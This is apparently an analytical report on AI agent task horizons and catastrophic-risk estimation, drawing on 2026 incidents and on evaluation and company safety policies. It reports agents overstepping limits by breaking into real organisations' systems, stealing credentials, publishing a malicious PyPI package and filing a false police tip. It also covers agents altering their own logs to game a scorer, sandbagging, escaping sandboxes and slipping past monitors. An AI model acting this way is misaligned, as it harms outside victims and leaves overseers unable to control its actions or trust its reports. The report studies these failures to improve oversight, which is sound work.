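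It is less clear what ended the attack. In its first statement, OpenAI credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping it. Wijk and colleagues found that activity declined after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but they don't know why those runs ended. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines, but the attack might have ended anyway. If so, the incident shows little about whether the agents could have kept their access against a determined response. There is one sign that they left a lasting foothold at OpenAI. On 19 July, agents running a different research model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

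The agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions, because they expected the automatic scorer to read them. Wijk and colleagues found successful alterations, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI maintains that none affected the logs its graders and monitors use, and it found little evidence that the agents tried to fool human reviewers. So even this deception was aimed at the automatic scorer rather than at defenders.

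The usual safeguards were off, as they were at AISI. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its production setup could reduce the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also found that agents were more likely to join in when their tasks were harder and when they had worked longer. Agents with longer task horizons will get longer assignments, and so more time to try something forbidden.

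Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the intrusion. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reports a second pause from 20 September to 1 October, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. In June, by contrast, OpenAI's staff had let the run continue after the first alert.

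### Break-ins that the victims missed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs. It began on 23 July and had turned up three incidents by the next day. Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises built by Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The earliest of these incidents dated from April. In August, Anthropic found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed.

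Anthropic reached two of the first three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in. Each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the agents had finished months before anyone looked. If half of all such break-ins were discovered within three months, an agent working for 34 hours would have about a 1% chance of being discovered before it finished.

The agents differed in how they responded to signs that a target was real. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, which shared a name with the fictional one in the exercise, but it never stopped for that reason. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In July, Anthropic cautiously took this as a good sign.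 By September, Anthropic had rerun the model from various points in the transcript and found that the model usually kept attacking, so the original stop may have been luck.

Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. To do this it needed an account, which required an email address. It thought it needed a phone number to get the address, and it tried several ways of getting money to pay for the number, all of which failed. It then found a free email service that the registry had not blocked, so it was able to publish the package without the small sum it had failed to raise.

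PyPI's automatic security removed the package after about an hour, the fastest outside detection in any of these incidents. By then, 15 real systems had already installed and run it. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

In July, Anthropic attributed the break-ins mainly to honest confusion, because the models kept describing the internet as simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to reckless pursuit of the task and biased reading of the evidence.

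The same bias caused a problem for monitoring. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents, and a live monitor that blocks dangerous actions reliably caught them. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning described everything as simulated and the monitor relied on that description. Anthropic found no attempt by any model to conceal evidence. An agent can therefore get past a monitor without trying to hide, and a test of deliberate evasion might not detect this.

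### A false tip to the police

Other incidents required much less skill. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude ran commands on someone else's server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, or reached data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judges that the real-world impact was minimal and that the behaviour was much less serious than the break-ins. It calls most of it "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete the task as given.

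In one case, Anthropic asked its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the date they were told as 7 October, 81 days after the tip.

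When the police looked, they found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and it had never reached an investigator. The spam label limited the damage, and this didn't depend on anyone knowing that an AI had written the tip. The agent had no harmful aim and nothing to hide, and it needed only minutes of simple work. A task horizon is no help in predicting an incident like this, because the danger comes from submitting the form, however easy it is to fill in.

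### An attack that people directed

The year before, hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It estimates that the agent did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few key decisions.

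Those people supplied much of what an agent acting alone would have to find for itself, including a purpose, accounts and a way to check results. The checking mattered because Claude sometimes claimed to have login details that did not work. The campaign is therefore good evidence that agents can do most of the technical work in a real attack, but weak evidence of catastrophe-relevant autonomy. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and banned the accounts over the following ten days. It could do so because the agent ran on Anthropic's own service, whereas attackers using a downloaded model would have had no account to ban.

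### New routes and uneven resistance

| Incident | First outside the agent to notice | Delay | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5's malicious package | The registry's automatic security | About an hour | Removal of the package, after 15 systems had run it |
| AISI's test | A GitHub user and a maintainer, then AISI's general monitoring | Up to three days before AISI's alert | The maintainer's refusal, then AISI's shutdown |
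| Hugging Face intrusion | Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring | A few days | Hugging Face's response, the end of many runs, or both |
| False police tip | Anthropic | 81 days until the police heard | A spam label |
| January break-in by Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's review of old transcripts | About seven months | No reported intervention |

The delays varied too much for a single detection half-life to describe them all. They depended less on how carefully the agent behaved than on whether anyone was monitoring the place where it acted. As far as Anthropic's account shows, the January break-in was no stealthier than the one at PyPI. But PyPI scans uploads, and the other victims had no comparable check that worked.

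In a sandbox, an agent has only the machines and weaknesses that the designers included or failed to remove. Outside, agents found strangers they could try to persuade, passwords that users had accidentally exposed, free services, and other agents that would share information. At AISI, one agent left its accounts where others working on the same challenge could find them, and later agents used those accounts. Because the real world offers these extra ways to succeed, lowering a sandbox success rate only to account for defenders could make a real plan look harder than it is.

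A volunteer maintainer and another GitHub user thwarted the attack in AISI's test before AISI knew about it, though neither was responsible for monitoring AI agents. Their suspicion was effective against an agent that argued with them in public, but maintainers have limited time, and agents can send proposals to many projects at once.

### Why the known incidents are a biased sample

Most of these incidents come from hacking tests with safeguards switched off, as do others that companies disclosed in the same weeks. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes an OpenAI incident at Irregular that closely resembled Anthropic's. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office, reports that a Meta model broke into an outside system after a testing company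 misconfigured its internet access. People had told these agents to hack something, so agents probably attack strangers less often in ordinary use than these cases suggest.

These incidents don't give a reliable rate even for tests. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The two reviews used different models, tasks and definitions of an incident, and many of the runs that Anthropic searched may never have had a working connection.

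The bias is in the opposite direction for detection, because agents that nobody caught are missing from the record. As an invented example, suppose 50 clumsy agents and 50 careful ones act against real systems, and people discover 90% of the clumsy cases and 10% of the careful ones. The public record would then contain 45 clumsy agents and five careful ones, making agents look far worse at evasion than they are. Recent incidents also look quicker to detect than they should. By early December 2026, an incident from October could be known only if someone had found it within about two months, whereas the January break-in had until August to come to light.

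Searching old transcripts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Anthropic's first search missed a break-in, and a second search, of about 481 million transcripts, found no others as serious. AISI has scanned around 40,000 of its own. Both organisations examined their own records and decided what to publish. Outside investigators also depend on the companies' cooperation. Wijk and colleagues write that, while drafting and editing, they took into account that their findings might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, though they stand by their conclusions.

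When a criminal runs an agent on a downloaded model, nobody else has the transcripts, so no such search is possible. Someone on the victim's side would have to notice the attack. Hugging Face did, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached did not.

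## What can a task horizon contribute to an estimate of catastrophic risk?

Nobody can work out the chance of a catastrophe by counting incidents like those of 2026, because the record is incomplete and none of them was a catastrophe. An assessor can instead break the path to a catastrophe into steps, estimate the chance of each, and multiply:

*P* = *a* × *u* × *o* × *c*

- *a* is the chance that an agent attempts a dangerous plan.
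- *u* is the chance that it could carry out the plan if nobody opposed it.
- *o* is the chance that it would still succeed against opposition, given that it could succeed without any.
- *c* is the chance that success would be catastrophic.

A task horizon informs only *u*. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) criticize capability tests in general for the same limitation. They compared AI with industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and found that most published estimates of AI risk only measure what models can do. They argue that capability scores should be inputs to a risk model that estimates the likelihood and amount of harm. They cite a formula by Wisakanto and colleagues that multiplies the chance that a capability exists, the chance that somebody misuses it and the chance that harm follows. That formula has no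 separate term for opposition, which is the term that matters most here.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other factors in a single formula for every route to disaster would hide important differences between the routes. The formula above therefore applies to one kind of plan at a time. It also leaves out disasters that no agent attempts, such as people gradually handing decisions to AI until they can't take them back.

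### The same horizon, fifty times apart

Suppose a plan would take a skilled person exactly as long as an agent's 50% horizon, so *u* is 0.5. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that *a* and *c* are both 0.1. If the defenders are good and *o* is 0.01, the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 20,000. If they are poor and *o* is 0.5, the chance is one in 400, which is fifty times as high for the same horizon.

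A more accurate horizon measurement would barely improve the risk estimate. If the true horizon were half or double the estimated one, *u* would be 25% or 71% on Ord's half-life curve, a difference of less than threefold. Even if the agent never made a technical mistake, the risk would only double.

If the plan is ten times as long as the horizon, *u* is 2^(−10), or about 0.1%. Doubling the horizon raises *u* to 3.1%, which multiplies the whole estimate by 32. Horizons are therefore most informative about plans that are still much longer than the horizon. Once the horizon is ten times as long as the plan, *u* is already about 93%, so further growth can add little.

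Some researchers already use test scores in this way for cyberattacks by people who have AI help. The risk model in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) includes the chance that each step of an attack succeeds and the damage from each successful attack, and experts judge how a given benchmark score would change these numbers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) scores an AI model by the hardest benchmark task it can complete in a single try, and multiplies the chances of success at each stage to get the chance of a successful attack. The benchmark score is measured, but experts still have to estimate how it would affect an attack on a defended target.

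### How long intruders stay hidden

Data on human intruders give some idea of how widely *o* might vary. Security companies report dwell time, the time between a break-in and its discovery. Mandiant's median for 2025 was 14 days across all its investigations, but 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers. Intruders using BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that hides on network equipment, stayed for nearly 400 days, far longer than the 90 days for which companies typically keep their logs. ThisDay's *Sophos Report* (2026) gives a median of three days for cases handled by Sophos, another security company.

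*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) gives the distribution of detection times behind Mandiant's median. About 42% of intrusions were detected within a week and another 20% within 30 days, but 12% went undetected for more than six months. The table shows the chance that an intruder would remain undetected throughout a plan. The first three rows apply the detection formula, with the median as the half-life, and the last row uses the recorded distribution.

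| Basis | One-week plan | 30-day plan | Six-month plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophos median (3 days) | 20% | 0.1% | Almost 0 |
| Mandiant median (14 days) | 71% | 23% | 0.01% |
| Mandiant espionage median (122 days) | 96% | 84% | 35% |
| Mandiant's recorded spread | 58% | 38% | 12% |

For a 30-day plan, the figures range from 0.1% to 84%, so a fiftyfold uncertainty about *o* is reasonable. The second and fourth rows describe the same intrusions, yet they differ about a thousandfold for a six-month plan. The formula assumes that every intruder runs the same risk of being found each day, but in reality defenders find careless intruders quickly, while a few others are very well hidden. An assessor who knew only the median would be far too confident that defenders would stop a long plan.

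Dwell time is also an imperfect measure of failure. A ransomware gang reveals itself when it demands payment, and by then it has usually done what it intended. ThisDay attributes the short Sophos median to the attackers' own movements as well as to faster defenders. The intruders took 3.4 hours to reach Active Directory, the system that manages accounts across a Windows network, so even three days left them plenty of time.

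Records of AI agents can't yet replace these human figures. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reviewed evaluations of agents and 22 incident reports. Most of the incidents during evaluations had no detection date. The evaluations used 17 different units for an attempt, and 79 of them counted running out of budget as failing. Nobody can calculate *o* from these records unless they consistently include how many agents tried, how long they had and when somebody noticed.

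### What a pass or a failure shows

If defenders only make a plan harder, an agent that can't carry it out in an undefended network can't carry it out in a defended one either. A short task horizon therefore puts an upper limit on the agent's chance of success against defenders. A long horizon removes that limit but doesn't show how likely the agent is to succeed against them.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how failing a test can change an assessor's estimate more than passing it. The assessor initially sees a 10% chance that an agent could beat a particular security team. Agents that could do so would pass an undefended version of the test 95% of the time, and agents that couldn't would still pass 60% of the time. The assessor's estimate should fall to 1.4% if the agent fails, but rise only to 15% if it passes.

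The size of this asymmetry depends on how easy the test is. If agents that couldn't beat the defenders passed only 5% of the time, a pass would raise the estimated probability that an agent could beat them to 68%. Cooperative tests become less informative about how agents would handle opposition as more agents pass them, and the leading models now pass most of the longest ones.

The machine learning professor David Krueger seems to hold the opposite view, that only a pass is informative. Zhang quotes him telling Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Krueger, however, is concerned with whether the system has a dangerous ability. A pass settles that question, but not whether the ability is enough to beat a defender. A failure would be evidence against both, if testers could be sure that the agent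 had reached its limit.

The evidence in Anthropic's (2025) pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 was strongly reassuring about plans that need long, reliable execution and evasion of detection, but less reassuring about harm from one-off actions. A single harmful act may take a skilled person only a few minutes, so an agent with a short task horizon could still commit it.

### When a failure misleads

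A task horizon may understate what an agent can do because testers gave it too few tokens. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its simulated networks, 40 times its limit for cyber horizons, and it thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that. Recent models benefit most from larger budgets, so the lower limit understates the newest models' abilities the most and probably makes progress look slower than it is.

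An agent might also fail on purpose. This error would be especially harmful because an agent that intends to carry out a dangerous plan has a reason to look incapable of it, so *u* would seem lowest where *a* is highest. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview was not good enough at deception to invalidate the company's evidence. However, Anthropic had seen the model take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and earlier versions had occasionally hidden what they were doing. Outside evidence would help, because this is a developer's judgement of its own model, based partly on tests that a deceptive model would try to distort.

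A model has to recognise that it is being tested in order to fail on purpose at the right moment. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. The evidence weighed slightly against models having situational awareness, but scoring the same studies more generously could reverse that result. The review covers only models released up to mid-2025, so it gives little reassurance about current ones.

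The third exception is that the real world may offer an easier route than the test. According to Mandiant, the vast majority of successful intrusions still result from basic human and systemic failures. In the intrusions it investigated, attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw 32% of the time, by talking someone into helping them over the phone 11% of the time, and by using access from an earlier break-in 10% of the time. An agent that can't find a new flaw in a hardened range may still be able to use a stolen password. The ceiling holds only if the agent has to follow the same route in the real world as in the test, so an assessor should estimate *u* for the easiest route the agent is likely to find.

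### Errors in both directions

Tests can therefore understate danger by limiting tokens, using simple scaffolds and setting targets that are harder than many real ones. They can also overstate it by leaving out defenders and, in some ranges, by giving the agent a foothold inside the network.

These errors cancel out only if they happen to be the same size. Suppose an agent would succeed unopposed 90% of the time, but a token limit reduces its test score to 45%. An assessor who uses that score as the agent's chance of success in a real attack has halved *u* and set *o* to 1. The errors cancel if the real *o* is 0.5. The assessor's figure is 25 times too high against a strong security team, where *o* is 0.02 and the agent's real chance is 1.8%. It is too low against a careless company, where *o* is 0.8 and the real chance is 72%.

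Only separate experiments have measured the sizes of these errors. A better scaffold almost tripled GPT-5's score in the university penetration test. In some of the dynamic cyber ranges, an attacker that had captured every target captured none when a defending agent was present. The experiments used different agents, networks and scoring, so their results can't be combined into a single correction. It is safer to correct *u* for budgets and scaffolds and estimate *o* separately for each kind of target.

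### The case that longer horizons mean more risk

If a plan would take a skilled person 160 hours, about a working month, an agent with a 16-hour horizon has about a 0.1% chance of completing it unopposed. An agent with a 160-hour horizon has a 50% chance, which is about 500 times higher. For the risk to stay the same, the other three factors together would have to fall 500-fold. They would have to fall within about a year, because that is how long tenfold growth in the horizon, or 3.3 doublings, would take at the pace Faisal reports.

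The growth in task horizons has been measured, and it doesn't depend on getting any one model's horizon right. Kwa and colleagues point out that even if their horizons were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead to agents that do days or weeks of software work within a decade. An error of that size would shift the dates by about two years at the original seven-month doubling time. Success also rose about as fast on messier tasks as on tidy ones, and AISI's cyber horizons grew at nearly the same rate as software horizons before two models exceeded the trend. The growth is therefore unlikely to come only from some peculiarity of METR's tasks.

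Nobody has measured whether the other factors will hold steady. Supporters of this case can argue that *a* may rise, because companies give more capable agents longer assignments and more access. They can also point out that when METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October, it agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough. If incapacity is the main protection, a measure of how fast it is disappearing is a measure of rising risk. But this argument is about plans that agents are still not capable of carrying out, and it applies much less to plans that are already within their horizons and that only defenders prevent.

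### The case that horizons say little about catastrophe

In 2025 Epoch AI published an essay warning against treating horizons as a general measure of ability. It cites a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu, which suggests that if researchers had measured horizons on chess, the computers of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days, and modern chess programs would have horizons of decades. The conversion from chess ratings to hours is speculative, but the example is relevant here because chess has an active opponent. Chess programs came to beat the best human players without getting any better at resisting attempts to switch them off, so even skill against an opponent may not carry over from one field to another.

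Current agents are much more general than chess programs, so the comparison exaggerates the point. But their measured performance still differs between fields. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. In Irregular's tests, evasion scores stayed near 50% while success at multi-stage attacks doubled. Epoch AI also notes that real work depends on context that a test supplies or leaves out, such as what was said in an earlier conversation. A dangerous plan would also depend on such context, including what the defenders already suspect.

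The remaining factors rest on much weaker evidence than *u*. Uuk and colleagues judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, which is a rating of the evidence's quality, not a probability. They called the evidence on autonomous replication speculative because the two studies they reviewed pointed in opposite directions. None of the 19 studies was a strong guide to behaviour outside the laboratory. They think such evidence may be impossible to obtain responsibly for the most dangerous properties, since researchers can't let an agent escape to find out whether it would. A good estimate of *a* may therefore never be available in advance.

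As for *c*, Sienicki and Sienicki argue that showing AI could cause severe disruption is far from showing that it could cause extinction or a permanent loss of human control. For either outcome, the harm would have to spread, attempts to stop it would have to fail, and people would have to be unable to recover. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and a long task horizon is not evidence for any of them.

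Sceptics also rely on untested assumptions, such as that evasion scores will stay flat and that defence will keep up with attack. Long-range forecasts of the horizon itself are sensitive to their assumptions too. In his January note for METR (2026), Kwa gives the example of a model that forecasts when AI will be able to automate coding. Changing one assumption, about how much horizon growth will accelerate, moves the forecast date between 2028 and 2050.

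Each case is strongest for a different length of plan. If a plan would take a skilled person years and can't be split among many agents, today's agents would probably fail even if no one opposed them, so each doubling of the horizon is evidence that the risk is rising. If a plan would take a skilled person a few days, the best agents may already have the technical skill, and the risk depends mostly on whether they try, who is watching them and how much damage they could do.

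## Should horizon measurements be supplemented with replication and evasion tests?

A task horizon can't show what an agent would attempt or how it would fare against opposition, so assessors need other evidence about plans already within the agent's horizon. Testers disagree about which tests provide that evidence, and METR has changed its emphasis as models have improved.

### General tests as an early warning

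The simplest policy is to measure general autonomy and treat a high score as a warning about every dangerous plan that depends on it. METR (2024) published an example protocol for doing this, and METR has not prioritized a separate threshold for replication. An agent that spreads across rented machines has to install software, find faults and recover from surprises, so it should do well on general tests before it can replicate. A developer that tracks the general score doesn't have to guess which dangerous plan will become possible first. METR wrote that its protocol would miss some important types of risk from autonomous systems, and that these need their own evaluations.

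In a sample safety policy for developers well behind the frontier, METR uses low-cost benchmarks as a first screen. The policy counts a model as safe from catastrophic risk only if its general ability is below a threshold, such as the level of the leading models of early 2024, and it scores far below those models and human experts on benchmarks of hazardous skills. Developers begin more thorough tests of specific dangers only when their models no longer meet these conditions.

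The screen works only if its threshold stays fixed. Qwen3.6-27B was well behind the leading models of spring 2026, but it left a working copy of itself on a weakly protected machine in a third of Palisade's runs. A developer that raised the threshold as the leading models improved could have skipped the replication test for this model.

Detailed reviews of leading models also use general tests. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, lists METR's own time-horizon measurement among the evidence.

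But an early warning is useful only if people can tell when they have received it. In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research as low. A commentary for security professionals, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the company was less sure of this than before because its best task-based tests had saturated, with models scoring too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by mid-July. That threshold concerns AI research, but a replication threshold based on general scores would have the same problem, because people would start arguing about whether a model had crossed it at about the time the scores stopped being informative.

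### Ruling out a necessary step

AISI designed RepliBench on the principle that an agent must complete every step of a plan, so failing one step can rule the plan out. It adapted fault tree analysis, an engineering method of working backwards from an accident to the failures that would have to occur together to cause it. AISI wanted the results to support inability-based safety cases, which are arguments that a model is safe because it can't do the harm in question, whatever it tries.

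Failing a test of one step rules out the most when every route to replication requires that step. An agent that fails an identity check may still get a machine by breaking into one. But it has to install a working copy of itself however it gets the machine, so an agent that can't do that can't replicate.

In 2025, replication tests gave some reassurance because models were worst at installing copies and keeping access to machines. By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was leaving working copies in 81% of Palisade's runs. Nobody has shown that agents can keep copies running while somebody tries to remove them, and this is the only undemonstrated step that every plan for lasting replication requires. A replication suite that omits it tests mostly what the best agents can already do, so it can no longer rule much out.

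Component tests can't show whether an agent could combine the steps, so AISI named end-to-end tests in realistic security environments as a direction for future work. It described its ControlArena project, which simulates an AI lab with realistic security measures, as a first step.

### When benchmarks run out

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The score showed that Astra had outgrown the benchmark, but not by how much. OpenAI also worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI then had experts try the model against a hardened browser and operating system, where it found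 more unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI did not conclude that Astra had reached the company's highest cyber rating until it had run all of these tests.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the source of its conclusions about rogue deployments, examined what four companies' agents could do and how the companies used and monitored them. For risks from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, METR considers repeated assessments of a whole company "much more promising" than the usual practice of assessing one model when it is released to the public. METR also gave little weight to benchmarks of how models tend to behave and to staged demonstrations of misalignment.

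There are two good reasons to assess the company rather than the model. First, an agent's chance of succeeding against opposition depends on the company's monitors and security staff, which a test of the model alone leaves out. Second, an agent can act long before release. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several practices used to manage them.

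Tests before release are often much narrower. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and tested its capabilities on five tasks. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It did not try to verify any threshold in Anthropic's policies or assess the model's alignment.

Horizon measurements and component tests are still worth doing alongside defended ranges, expert red teams and company-wide assessments. A company-wide assessment ends in a judgement, which is harder to repeat or compare over time than a score. Horizons remain informative about plans far beyond an agent's present reach, and failing a component test can rule out a route to replication. The more expensive methods are most justified for the few leading models whose abilities the cheaper ones can no longer measure.

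### What developers' policies require

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all made replication less prominent in their safety policies.

OpenAI's research category for replication no longer delays releases, but its cyber threshold can. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. OpenAI then requires safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. The safeguards must be able to detect and contain such actions quickly, during internal development as well as after release. OpenAI therefore guards against autonomous action because of a model's skill at attacking, although neither condition for the Critical level mentions hiding or replicating.

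In 2024, Anthropic stopped treating replication as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, but it does assess the risk of misaligned autonomous action. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for obligations that would apply once a model crossed a capability threshold. They found the risk very low, though not negligible. Anthropic's more recent threat model, as worded in *Autonomy Threat Models*, covers systems with extensive access to sensitive assets and a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". This includes evasion, but assessors could easily disagree about what counts as moderate.

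Crossing a threshold may not force a company to stop. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped a unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if the company could not provide enough assurance about the risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company needed the flexibility.

Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, had a threshold for models that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of themselves on rented hardware. The company removed it in a February 2025 revision and added a level for models with enough situational awareness and stealth that, without further safeguards, it could not rule out that they would seriously undermine human control. Of the three companies' thresholds, this is the closest to one for evasion.

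### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. One of its main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also argues that unknown, severe misalignment is unlikely and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent many kinds of harm. The limitations it lists include the possibility that the models have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised its estimate of the misalignment risk from very low to low.

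METR's reviewers agreed with that rating, but had serious reservations. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training would prevent harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

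If the risk is low mainly because models can't do enough, the reassurance lasts only until the next significantly better model. Anthropic then has to show again what its models can't do, while they pass more and more of the tests that could show it. This makes tests of evasion and persistence more valuable, because they are among the few that leading agents still often fail. METR's doubt about the methods also matters, because a low rating is weak evidence of low risk if Anthropic would probably have given the same rating had the risk been higher.

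Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the process.

METR has since had much better access. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same use of its internal tools as its own risk team, and that Anthropic has no right to veto the risk analysis they publish. Readers outside the company have gained less. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other AI developers. Much of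 that evidence was also open to several interpretations.

Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that readers should not be asked to take such judgements on trust. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims are too vague to verify. She therefore argues that outside investigators should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can check their conclusions and judge the investigators' competence.

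Gyges (2026) is harsher in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is understaffed and has close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. An accountant with comparable ties to a client, Gyges argues, would have to step aside. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but they are weaker reasons to discount its evidence, provided that it can publish enough for others to check.

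### The risk to outsiders

The incidents of 2026 showed that a realistic test can harm people who never agreed to take part. AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of giving agents internet access when models were weaker, and had not reconsidered quickly enough as they improved. Tests intended to be offline can also cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in all four of its break-ins, a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly isolated exercise to the internet.

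Testers have since changed their practice. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, made three changes and was ready to resume most of its evaluations at the start of October:

- It placed tighter controls on internet access, which staff now have to justify instead of granting by default.
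- It introduced monitoring that watches a run as it happens and can flag or block actions outside the task.
- It reconsidered how it designs tests, including by checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

Open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic went further in October and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

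OpenAI now trains and tests its frontier models in offline environments. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the barriers around them. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths and communicate between tasks that OpenAI had tried to isolate. This is useful evidence about what agents can do against fixed defences, and it shows that testers should not assume a sandbox will hold.

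Offline tests leave out most of the unplanned opportunities that agents used in the real incidents. Tests with defenders lose less by going offline, since the security team can work inside the simulated network. The danger to outsiders is therefore a strong objection to testing agents on the open internet, but a weak one to testing them on simulated networks with defenders, such as AISI's planned ranges with active defences.

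### Cost, small samples and harmful know-how

Finding enough time and human defenders for repeated evasion tests is a bigger problem than paying for the computing. Telling a 51% success rate from a 61% one takes about 380 independent attempts, as calculated earlier for evasion. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so 380 attempts at that price would cost about $64,000. METR had access to Opus 5.5 for about two weeks. In that time, a tester could fit in 21 runs of 15.4 hours one after another, so 380 runs would need about 18 copies of the network running at once. The network would be easy to copy, but 18 human security teams to defend the copies would be very hard to find. AISI also took five months to build Zero Energy, which has no defenders.

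A sensible compromise is to use an unchanging automated defender for the many repeated runs and a human team for a few. The automated defender lets evaluators compare models, and the human team tests whether an agent that beats the software can also beat people who adapt to it.

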